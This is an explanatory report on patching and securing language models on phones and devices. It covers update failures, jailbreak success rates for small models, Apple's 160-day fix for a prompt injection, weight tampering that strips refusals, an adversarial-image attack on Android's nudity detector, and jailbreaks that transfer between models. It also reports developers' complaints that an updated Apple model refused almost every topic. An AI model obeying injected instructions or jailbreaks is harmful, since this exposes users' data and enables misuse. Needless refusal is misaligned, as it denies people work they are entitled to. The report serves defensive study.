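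Threatpost wrote that the locks could no longer lock. Graham Cluley's *Hundreds of ‘smart’ locks bricked by flubbed remote update* quotes a milder account, in which the access codes stopped working but physical keys still did. LockState told customers that many of them could use a key, though this was little help to an Airbnb host in another city. Customers could send the lock in for repair or wait 14 to 18 days for a new one, according to Gizmodo Australia (2017), and LockState offered them a free year of its online service.

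Two common precautions might have prevented this. The lock could have checked that the firmware was for its own model before installing it. It could also have kept the old firmware and gone back to it when the new version failed to connect.

Google's Chromecast had the opposite problem in March 2025, when devices stopped working because they had not received an update. A Chromecast plays video or music from a phone on a television or speaker. Before connecting, the phone's app checks a digital certificate to confirm that Google made the device. That certificate depends on a second one, which belongs to a Google certificate authority. For the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio, the second certificate expired on 9 March, after ten years. TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning* (2025) explains that apps could no longer verify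 the devices and rejected them, although the hardware still worked. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) reports that owners saw an "untrusted device" message suggesting the firmware might be out of date.

Many people respond to a message like that by resetting the device to its factory settings, but a reset Chromecast could not be set up again. Google (2025) warned users on its support forum not to reset their devices. On 13 March, Google began sending out firmware that moved the devices to a new certificate authority, according to PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week’s outage?* (2025). Google expected the update to reach all connected devices the next day. People who had already reset their devices also needed a new version of the Google Home app, which did not reach everyone until 20 March.

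Google was still in business and could fix its ten-year-old product. If the maker had closed, apps would have rejected hardware that still worked. Connected devices commonly rely on certificates that expire, so a device that nobody maintains may stop working. Its owner would lose the use of it, but other people may be safer if the device also had a dangerous flaw.

The security company CrowdStrike caused much greater disruption on 19 July 2024 by sending a faulty file to all its customers at once. Its program, Falcon, watches for attacks by comparing activity on a computer with patterns that the company sends out. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company had introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields earlier that year, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because the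 patterns in use had a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the program never looked for a 21st value.

One of the new patterns on 19 July did need the 21st value. The program tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Because it runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's tool for checking new patterns was also written for 21 values, so it approved the file.

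The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and it crashed about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft put this at less than 1% of Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. The others kept restarting and crashing, so they couldn't easily download a correction. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon back online.

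CrowdStrike already released full versions of Falcon in stages. According to its preliminary review (CrowdStrike, 2024), each version went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These versions included the AI models that Falcon uses to detect attacks. The patterns went through a faster channel without the same stages, because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. It has since added stages to that channel and given customers more control over it.

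If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the computers that received it, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would have noticed within minutes. A bad update to a language model would be harder to catch this way because the model would not crash. It might only give worse answers to some questions, and the first users could easily miss that before the update reached everyone. Waiting longer at each stage would give them more time to notice, but it would also delay urgent safety fixes.

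### How quickly the unpatched share falls

A simple formula shows how delays and permanent holdouts combine. Let U(t) be the share of devices still unpatched t days after a fix comes out:

U(t) = u + (1 − u)e^(−kt)

Here u is the share of devices that never update, and k is the rate at which the rest update. If the number of these still waiting to update halves every 30 days, k is 0.693 divided by 30, or about 0.023 per day.

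If 10% of one billion devices never update and the rest update with a half-life of 30 days, one eighth of the other 900 million, or about 112 million, are still waiting after 90 days. Adding the 100 million that never update gives about 212 million unpatched devices. After a year, almost all the devices that will ever update have done so, and about 100 million are left. These inputs are only illustrative, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

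| Share that never updates | Half-life for the rest | Unpatched after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30 days | 550 million | 212 million | 100 million |
| 10% | 15 days | 325 million | 114 million | 100 million |
| 5% | 30 days | 525 million | 169 million | 50 million |

Faster updates help a lot in the first three months but make no difference after a year, when the only devices still unpatched are those that never update. An attacker can use a device on any day it is unpatched, so devices that eventually update add to the danger as well as those that never do. In the first row of the table, the 100 million devices that never update are exposed for a total of 36.5 billion device-days in the first year, and the 900 million that do update are exposed for about 39 billion.

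Real updates can be much faster or slower than this. CrowdStrike's file reached millions of computers in little more than an hour, and Google expected to repair every connected Chromecast within about a day of starting. But Android 16 was still missing from 92.5% of Android devices after almost six months. The formula describes Android badly because it assumes that every device can update from the first day, but many owners were still waiting for their phone's maker to release the new version.

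Windows 10 in businesses fits the curve better. Its share in Lansweeper's data fell from around 43% in October 2025 to 18.6% in June 2026, so about 10% of the remaining machines moved off it each month. In July the share fell to 16.9%, another 9% of the remainder, although Libeer writes that migration has "slowed to a crawl". This nearly steady rate gives a half-life of about seven months, with no sign yet of a group that will never move. StatCounter's figures barely changed between July and September, which does look like such a group, but they include home users, who can get free patches until October 2027 and have little reason to hurry. Installing a new operating system is a bigger job than installing a patch, so a half-life of seven months is probably too long for most patches.

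The formula also treats u as fixed, but u grows when a maker ends support and shrinks as people throw old devices away. For language models, it depends mostly on how the model got onto the device. It should be close to zero for models in Chrome, which updates automatically, but may be close to 100% for open-weight models that people downloaded themselves.

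## Weaknesses of small models and what repairing them involves

With a language model, producing a fix that works can be harder than delivering it.

### Why a model has no faulty line to replace

CrowdStrike's 2024 crash happened because a program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Checking the length of the list first would have prevented the crash. Changing code can also break something else, but a programmer can see which parts of the program depend on the changed line and test them.

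Suppose a talking toy tells a child that a cleaning fluid is safe to drink. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that a model's file contains a list of standard mathematical operations and the weights to use in them. A separate program carries out the operations, and it is working correctly when the toy gives its dangerous answer. The answer comes from billions of multiplications, and the weights involved also help the toy answer correctly about milk and juice, so nobody can fix the error by finding a sentence about cleaning fluid in the file and deleting it.

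The maker can retrain the model on examples of the right answer, but children will ask the question in ways the examples don't cover. Guyomard and colleagues describe the same difficulty in an image model that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each picture is a list of 150,528 numbers. If one slight change to those numbers makes the model give a wrong answer, a vast number of other slight changes will too, so training the model on one altered picture does little to correct its errors on the others. Training on many altered pictures helps more, but often makes the model worse at its ordinary work.

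Quantisation can partly undo a correction that works at full precision, or give it side effects. With the four values from the earlier example (−0.075, −0.025, 0.025 and 0.075), every weight between 0 and 0.05 becomes 0.025. If retraining moves a weight from 0.037 to 0.045, the copy on the phone does not change, but a move from 0.049 to 0.051 changes the phone's copy from 0.025 to 0.075. Apple reduces this problem by including the rounding in the training. Even so, a developer that offers a model in two sizes, each at two levels of compression, has four versions to test after every correction.

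### Filters, adapters and new weights

The toy's maker could add a filter that blocks questions about drinking household products, train an adapter to answer them properly, or replace the model. The times in the table are rough guesses for a maker that already has the staff and an update channel.

| Repair | Size of download | Time to prepare | What it leaves unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New filter | Tiny for a list of rules, larger for a small classifier | Hours to days | The model still has the flaw, unusual wordings may get past the filter, and it will block some harmless questions |
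| New adapter | About 160 megabytes for Apple's 2025 model | Days to weeks | The old behaviour remains in the base weights, and each new base model needs a new adapter |
| New weights | About 0.75 gigabytes for Apple's 2025 model, about 4 for Chrome's | Weeks to months | Other behaviour may change, and the flaw may survive in questions nobody tested |

Sending an adapter of that size to 200 million devices would mean transferring 32 petabytes of data, compared with 150 petabytes for the whole Apple model. Adapters also need less training data. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. It also told developers to check each adapter's safety, and its quality on every version of the model. Now that Apple has withdrawn adapters, an app developer who finds a flaw in Apple's model can only change the prompts, add a filter or switch to another model.

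For an urgent flaw, a maker would sensibly combine two of these repairs, releasing a filter within days to block the worst cases and new weights when they are ready. The filter should stay until tests of the new model show that the filter is no longer necessary.

### Apple's 160-day repair

On 15 October 2025, RSAC told Apple about a prompt injection that made the iPhone's on-device model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection worked in 76% of RSAC's tests with 100 random prompts, getting past both the model's safety training and the filters that RSAC believes Apple places around the model. An attacker might have used the injection to reach data, such as health records or family videos, in any app that relied on the model.

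Apple added its defences in version 26.4 of its operating systems, released on 24 March 2026, 160 days after RSAC's report. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) gives the release date and describes dozens of other security fixes, but has no entry for the language model. Apple changed both the model and its filters in 26.4, and outsiders can't tell which change stopped the attack.

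Owners went without protection for those 160 days, although Apple may have had a fix long before it had a release to put it in. Until March, RSAC could suggest little except avoiding apps that combined Apple's model with sensitive data. Owners then had to install the update. With the 30-day half-life used as an illustration in the previous section, half of those who would ever update would still have been exposed 190 days after RSAC's report. RSAC found no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

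In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer of an app that builds dashboards from web articles complained that the new version of the model refused almost every topic, even "MIT Innovation". The app had worked well on 26.3. A second developer reported the same problem. Apple had intended the opposite, announcing that the improved filters would block fewer harmless requests. Two complaints are weak evidence of a widespread problem, and no evidence links the refusals to the repair of RSAC's flaw.

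Developers can retest their prompts, as Apple advises, but they cannot keep the old model for users who upgrade. Apple offers no way to tie an app to one version of the model, according to a reply in another forum thread, *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*. A user could keep the old model only by staying on 26.3 and missing all the other security fixes.

### Are small models easier to misuse?

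RSAC's attack came from outside, but a model's own user may also try to misuse it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, such as helping with fraud. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested jailbreaks on 12 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak prompts that others had published. The table shows the share of requests that each of eight models carried out.

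| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | With a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |

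Larger models were much harder to jailbreak within the Qwen and Llama families, but size did not reliably predict resistance across families. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini resisted jailbreaks far better than other models small enough for a phone, and better than Mixtral, which has 12 times as many parameters.

Much of the gap was there before anyone used a jailbreak, which is easier to see in odds (successes divided by failures). Jailbreaks raised the odds from 0.13 to 2.4 for the smallest Qwen model, a factor of about 18, and from 0.018 to 0.14 for the largest, a factor of about 8. Across all 12 models, the factor was between 6 and 18. A test with plain requests therefore ranks models in roughly the right order but makes all of them look much safer than they are.

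With 400 requests, each percentage could be off by up to 5 points, which is small compared with these differences. A bigger problem is that Pal ran the models with up to 7 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits per weight and reached the larger ones through online services. The compression, or extra filters on those services, could explain part of the gap. An automatic classifier judged the answers, and it agreed least with a human checker on the models that were easiest to jailbreak. Those models also produced many confused answers that were neither clear refusals nor clear help. After Pal subtracted the share of confused answers from each model's score, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, against 16% for the large ones.

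Other research has found a weaker link with size. Pal cites HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark that found no relation between size and resistance within families of models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) tested nine jailbreak methods on models from several families. Between models with about 7 billion parameters and those with 13 or 14 billion, the average success rate fell from 59% to 38% for Qwen 1.5 and from 44% to 33% for Llama 2, but rose from 55% to 64% for Vicuna.

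Huang and colleagues tested six models small enough for edge devices in July 2026. The share of harmful prompts that a model clearly refused ranged from 20% for Phi-3.5-mini to 100% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test used only ten prompts, so a model that refused nine might have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Most of the differences between the six models therefore mean little, but the gap between two refusals and ten is too wide to be chance.

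Phi-3.5-mini, the worst model in this test, was the best small model in Pal's. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues counted any answer without a clear refusal as a failure, even if it was harmless. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) also looked for refusals in *LiteLMGuard*, and Phi-3.5-mini failed to refuse only 4% to 6% of plain harmful requests. The choice of ten prompts, or how Huang and colleagues set up the model, probably matters more.

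Small models are easier to jailbreak on average, but a company choosing one for a phone would learn more from testing the candidates than from comparing their parameter counts. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The newest one Huang and colleagues tested, a small Gemma 4 from the family on which Google's next phone model is based, refused nine of the ten prompts. A jailbroken small model may also be less useful to a criminal. In Pal's tests, 31% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to jailbreak prompts were confused.

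### What quantisation does to safety training

After a model has learned language and facts, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, which adjusts its existing weights. Rounding the weights coarsely might undo some of these adjustments while leaving the model's general ability intact. Measurements by Huang and colleagues give this idea little support. Between full precision and 4 bits, no model's result changed by more than one prompt in ten. Of the three models that changed, two refused more prompts after compression.

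Nakka and colleagues also blame quantisation for unsafe answers. They tested seven quantised models with 1.9 billion to 3.8 billion parameters. Three of them answered between 84% and 98% of plain harmful requests, while Llama 3.2 answered less than 3%. Since all seven were quantised, most of that difference must have another cause, probably how much safety training each model received.

Earlier work that Nakka and colleagues cite did find that models became easier to mislead as they were compressed to fewer bits. Pal cites research that found 4-bit compression usually had a mild effect on refusals. The danger from ordinary 4-bit compression therefore seems modest. There is much less evidence about 2-bit compression, which Apple reported using for its 2025 model.

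Deliberate tampering is more worrying. Nakka and colleagues describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who produced models that behaved well at full precision but harmfully after quantisation. Somebody could publish such a model on a download site, and people who checked only the full-precision version would find nothing wrong. Anyone who compresses a model for a phone should therefore test the compressed file, even if the original passed every test.

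Someone who can edit a model's file may need to change very little of it to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat that mattered for refusing such requests but not for ordinary tasks. Altering 0.19% of the model's weights stopped it from refusing 53 of 100 harmful requests, while its score on a short test of general ability fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. Altering 2.95% of the weights raised the number of requests it didn't refuse to 91, but lowered the test score to 47.1%.

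In a model of this size, 0.19% is about 13 million weights. Karamat and Chamon changed them in software, on one model from 2023, and did not attack a real device. An attacker who could disturb only a few bits of a phone's memory would need an attack that works by changing far fewer weights. But for someone who can replace the model file, changing 13 million weights is no harder than changing one. The change would affect every later request, including those the model handles in the background, whereas a jailbreak has to be in the input each time. A maker that checked only whether its model still gave good answers to ordinary questions could easily miss the damage.

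### When the attacker has a copy of the model

Someone who copies a model from a device can try as many attacks as they like on their own computer, with no provider to notice the odd requests and close the account.

Guyomard and colleagues did this with SafetyCore, a service that Google introduced on Android in November 2024. It includes an image model that detects nudity, which the Google Messages app uses to blur pictures and show a warning. The researchers copied the model from a Pixel 6 phone and studied it offline until they could slightly alter a picture to change how the model classified it. They altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. They report that the same approach lets explicit pictures through without a warning, but they did not publish examples for ethical reasons.

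Three pictures are enough to demonstrate a weakness but not to measure how often the attack succeeds. The researchers never had to touch a victim's phone, because they prepared the pictures using their own copy of the same model that runs on other people's phones. The section "What happens when millions of copies share a flaw" discusses attacks that carry over between copies.

SafetyCore stored its model unencrypted. Encryption would have slowed the researchers down, but the phone has to decrypt a model to run it, and Guyomard and colleagues note that someone with full control of the phone can copy the model at that moment. Hiding the weights also doesn't prevent every attack. RSAC's prompt injection worked on Apple's model even though, as far as RSAC could tell, users and apps cannot read that model's weights.

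This kind of attack is harder with text, because an attacker can change a pixel by 1% but not a word. Language models on phones increasingly accept images, so they may have the same weakness. But outside researchers can also study a model they can copy, and those who publish their findings give the maker a chance to respond.

Researchers have found more ways to attack on-device models than to protect them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, in which altered inputs mislead a model, as in the SafetyCore case, but none of the defence papers addressed them. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of the maker's intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. Companies have more reason to pay for research that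 protects their models from competitors than for research that protects users.

The review counted papers, so it is a poor guide to how well any particular phone is protected. Makers can also use defences that researchers developed for models in general, such as training on altered inputs.

### Defences that run on the device

A device can block harmful requests while offline. Nakka and colleagues built LiteLMGuard, a small classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the language model and determines whether the model should answer. They trained it on prompts written with the help of ChatGPT, then ran it on three phones, where it added an average delay of about 0.135 seconds.

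Researchers tested LiteLMGuard with two sets of harmful requests, one of 50 and one of 120, in plain form and with two jailbreak methods. On average, it prevented more than 87% of the unsafe answers that seven small models would otherwise have given. With plain requests, the weakest models went from answering at least 84% to answering 12% or less. LiteLMGuard blocked one of the jailbreak methods every time. With the other, up to 18% of requests still got an unsafe answer, depending on the model.

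A filter also has to let harmless requests through. LiteLMGuard misjudged a little over 2% of the prompts in a test set drawn from the same collection as its training data. At the same error rate in daily use, it would wrongly refuse about one in every 50 harmless requests. People may tolerate that from a chatbot, but it would be more annoying in an assistant they used all day.

Because LiteLMGuard is separate from the language model, it can catch harmful requests even if someone has tampered with the model's weights. It can also work with different models without retraining. But it only helps while it stays in place. A parent could rely on it to protect a child who uses a family tablet, whereas an adult who wanted harmful answers could run the same model in an app without the filter.

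Mia and colleagues developed GUARD-SLM, a defence that uses a small classifier to detect harmful prompts before the language model starts to answer. The classifier examines the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt, which tend to form different patterns for harmful and harmless prompts. In tests on Llama-2-7B with this defence, eight of nine jailbreak methods never succeeded, and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. The average processing time was 0.43 seconds, compared with between 1.1 and 38 seconds for seven other defences.

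Those times were measured on powerful data centre and workstation processors, so they are a poor guide to speed on a phone. The classifier also depends on the internal patterns of one model, so a maker that replaced the weights would probably have to retrain it. Mia and colleagues leave tests of attacks that adapt to the defence for future work. On a phone, an attacker who copied the model could also copy the classifier and practise against both.

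## What happens when millions of copies share a flaw

The altered pictures that fooled Android's nudity detector would probably have worked on any phone with the same version of the model. Engineers call it common-mode failure when many parts fail together because of a shared cause.

Language models are slightly less predictable because they usually pick each token partly at random, so two copies may word an answer differently. Their mistakes are still very similar. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, 11 of them with fewer than 15 billion parameters, on quantities that people can only estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together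 perfectly. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging their answers reduced the error of a typical model by only 1.7%.

Copies that share a flaw fail at the same time only if they receive the same input at the same time. If a toy gives a dangerous answer to a question that children rarely ask, the failures will be scattered over years. But many devices can get the same input at once from sources such as a popular web page, a big news story or an attacker who sends one message to millions of phones.

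### How correlation changes the size of a bad day

Suppose each of N devices has a probability p of failing on a given day, and the correlation between any two of them is r. On average Np devices fail, and the variance of that number is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each device adds p(1 − p) to the variance by itself, for a total of Np(1 − p). Each device also adds rp(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other devices, for a total of N(N − 1)rp(1 − p). With millions of devices, there are so many pairs that the second total dominates even when the correlation r is small.

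If 100 million devices each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the average is 100,000 failures a day, whatever the correlation between them. If the devices fail independently, the standard deviation is about 316, so almost every day has between 99,000 and 101,000 failures. If the correlation between any two devices' failures is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 316,000.

The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation three times the average means many quiet days and a few very bad ones. The formula does not determine how bad they are. For example, 1.1 million devices might fail on one day in 11 and none on the other days. Or about 99,000 might fail on an ordinary day and all 100 million on one day in 100,000, which is about once in 270 years. Both patterns have an average of 100,000 failures a day and a correlation of about 1%.

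*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for language models, too, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together. When 67 models from 21 providers tried the same maths problems, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2% predicted from the correlations. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Even so, a company that used correlations between pairs of devices to estimate how many could fail at once might get a number that is far too low.

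### The argument over monoculture

Security experts worried about uniformity long before language models. Dan Geer and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, they were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). They wrote that the only way to stop this was to avoid a monoculture.

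One of those colleagues later set out the main objections in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). Schneier points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have reached. Running two operating systems also takes more money and expertise than running one, and two systems provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties that protect South American farmers from blight.

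Firewalls and device settings protect language models less than they protect other software. A prompt injection can arrive as ordinary text in a web page or message, which a firewall would not normally block. Differences between apps, such as their instructions to the model and their filters, may still stop some attacks.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider recommended uniform desktop computers with some variety added automatically in their 2008 workshop report for the US Air Force, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. Experts can set up one standard configuration well, which protects against the many attacks that exploit bad settings. To protect against flaws in the shared software, each computer would arrange its programs in memory at random, so an attack that relied on a particular arrangement would usually crash the program instead of taking it over.

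Varying the memory layout of the software that runs a language model would help protect that software, but it would not stop a jailbreak, because the software would still compute the same answers from the same weights.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that a monoculture can do harm even if nobody attacks it. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, whereas its own ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

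This loss doesn't apply directly to phones, because they don't compete for a limited supply of right answers, but the incentive does. Each app developer can sensibly choose the free model already on the phone, and none of them has to account for the risk created when everyone makes the same choice.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that people and competing algorithms already share many errors, so the realistic alternative is less varied than the 2021 model assumed. If firms are free to choose, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a limit on the loss in a hiring market and no grave risk to overall welfare. These limits apply to the average quality of hires, so they are little reassurance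 about an attacker searching for the worst possible input.

Hedden and Raghavan add that a single system could combine several algorithms and do as well as a varied market. This would be hard on a phone, which has little memory for extra models. It also might not help much, because when Fortuna and Bertalanič tried mixtures of five models, no mixture beat its best single model.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to systems that share parts but are not identical. It compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen by chance. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three will fail 0.1% of people, so an observed rate of 1% would be ten times the expected rate. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted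 it. Training only a new final layer produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model. Apple's adapters were somewhere in between.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering more than 350 language models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

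Several 2026 papers measure how strongly models' errors correlate on other tasks. *Hidden Clones* covers 17 models that answer questions about images, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* covers forecasts by three older models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* covers models' judgments of which of two answers was better, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* uses a set of 62 tasks.

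| Source | Models compared | Correlation of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different open-weight models | 0.59 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Models from the same family | 0.67 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Models from different families | 0.53 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
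| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | A leading model and an open-weight one | 0.07 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | A cluster of similar models | 0.90 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |

The results vary too much for a single figure to be useful. Claude and Gemini made nearly unrelated errors on one set of tasks and very similar errors on another, though the versions may have differed. Some agreement is unavoidable, because hard questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

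Most of these papers still find that models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the problem may grow as small models improve. Like Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

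The formula gives a rough idea of how much variety would help. With many devices, the standard deviation grows with the square root of r. If all the devices received the same input, replacing copies of one model (r = 0.91) with a mixture of different models (r = 0.59) would reduce the standard deviation by only about 19%. If the mixture's correlation were 0.07, the reduction would be about 72%. The 0.07 figure comes from pairing leading models with open-weight ones, so a large hosted model may be a better check on a phone's answers than a second small model.

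### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attacker who looks for an input that fools several models may find more shared weaknesses than the models' ordinary mistakes suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to obey planted instructions. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

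Attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the least resistant, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 but worked on other vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time. Only 44 attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants could also adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the overlap.

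None of the 13 was a phone model. If the pattern holds for smaller models, an attack on a strong hosted model would often work on phones too, while an attack on a weak phone model would mostly threaten other weak ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives one example of a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter model that also worked on a 125-million-parameter model with a different design.

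*One Leak Away* (2025) finds that jailbreaks developed on a base model work much better on its retrained versions than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similarities in how the models represent text internally. Google's next phone model is based on Gemma 4, which anyone can download and use to develop jailbreaks that may also work on the phone model.

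### How different products end up with similar models

Many models that look like separate products descend from the same base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds strong resemblances within families. One base model from IBM had 146 descendants. A flaw in such a model can spread to products made by unrelated companies.

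Models built from different base models may have learned from much the same web pages, including the same errors. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, can also pass on errors. If the large model always gives the wrong date for an event, the small one will tend to learn that date. Since Apple's phone model learned from Google's Gemini, someone who asks both an iPhone and an Android phone may be getting less of a second opinion than they think. None of these measurements compared the two phones' models.

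A model's origins are not always public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two models. A buyer who chose two brands for variety could easily get nearly the same model twice.

### When variety is safer

Using different models on different devices limits how many devices one flaw can affect, but each model needs its own tests and patches. If every device runs the same model, an attacker can use one flaw against all of them, though the maker also has only one model to fix. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the fix or the attack spreads faster.

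Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million devices run the same model, and an attack each day reaches 1% of the devices it hasn't yet reached, until every device receives a fix. If the devices were instead divided equally among four models, the attack might work on all the devices running one model and half of those running the other three. That would reduce the number of vulnerable devices to 62.5 million, but the same staff would need four times as long to repair all four models.

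| Time to repair one model | Time to repair four | Devices attacked, one model | Devices attacked, four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 12 days | 3.0 million | 7.1 million |
| 30 days | 120 days | 26.0 million | 43.8 million |
| 180 days | 720 days | 83.6 million | 62.5 million |
| Never | Never | 100 million | 62.5 million |

In this example, the single model is safer if its maker can repair it within about 94 days, when the attack would reach 61% of the devices. A faster attack leaves less time for the repair. If the attack reached half the remaining devices each day, it would pass 61% on the second day, and even a three-day repair would be too slow.

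The result also depends heavily on who does the repairs. If four companies could each repair their own model as quickly as one company repairs the single model, four models would be safer at every speed in the table. Apple and Google can come close to this, but a toy company that uses four different AI models probably cannot. It may do better with one model that specialists maintain. Schneier similarly argues that one system secured by experts is safer than two set up by people with less skill.

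The table covers only one attack, which makes variety look better than it is, because four models will probably have more flaws in total than one model. If each of the four had as many flaws as a single shared model, and no attack worked on more than one of them, there would be four times as many attacks, each reaching a quarter as many devices. The worst attack would be smaller, but the average total number of victims would be the same, or higher if repairs took longer.

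Running the same model on every device therefore suits Chrome, which can replace its model soon after Google has a new one ready. It is a poor choice for toys and appliances that will never be updated, provided the alternatives are equally well tested. Apple's 160-day repair would be too slow to meet the 94-day limit.

Even a company that can update every device within hours has reason to keep two versions in use briefly by releasing each update in stages, which CrowdStrike did not do with its faulty file.

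## How botnets took over millions of devices

Criminals have repeatedly taken over millions of devices through factory passwords and faulty software. Most were cameras, routers and television boxes that nobody was maintaining. A large group of infected devices controlled by someone other than their owners is called a botnet. There is no public record of anyone taking over devices on this scale through the language models on them, so botnets are the best available evidence of what can happen when millions of devices share a flaw and few owners fix it.

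### The life of a botnet

Most botnets begin with a program that tries one internet address after another until it finds a vulnerable device. The program gets in with a factory password or through a known flaw, then installs malicious software. From then on, the device regularly contacts a command server for instructions, and its owner may not notice anything.

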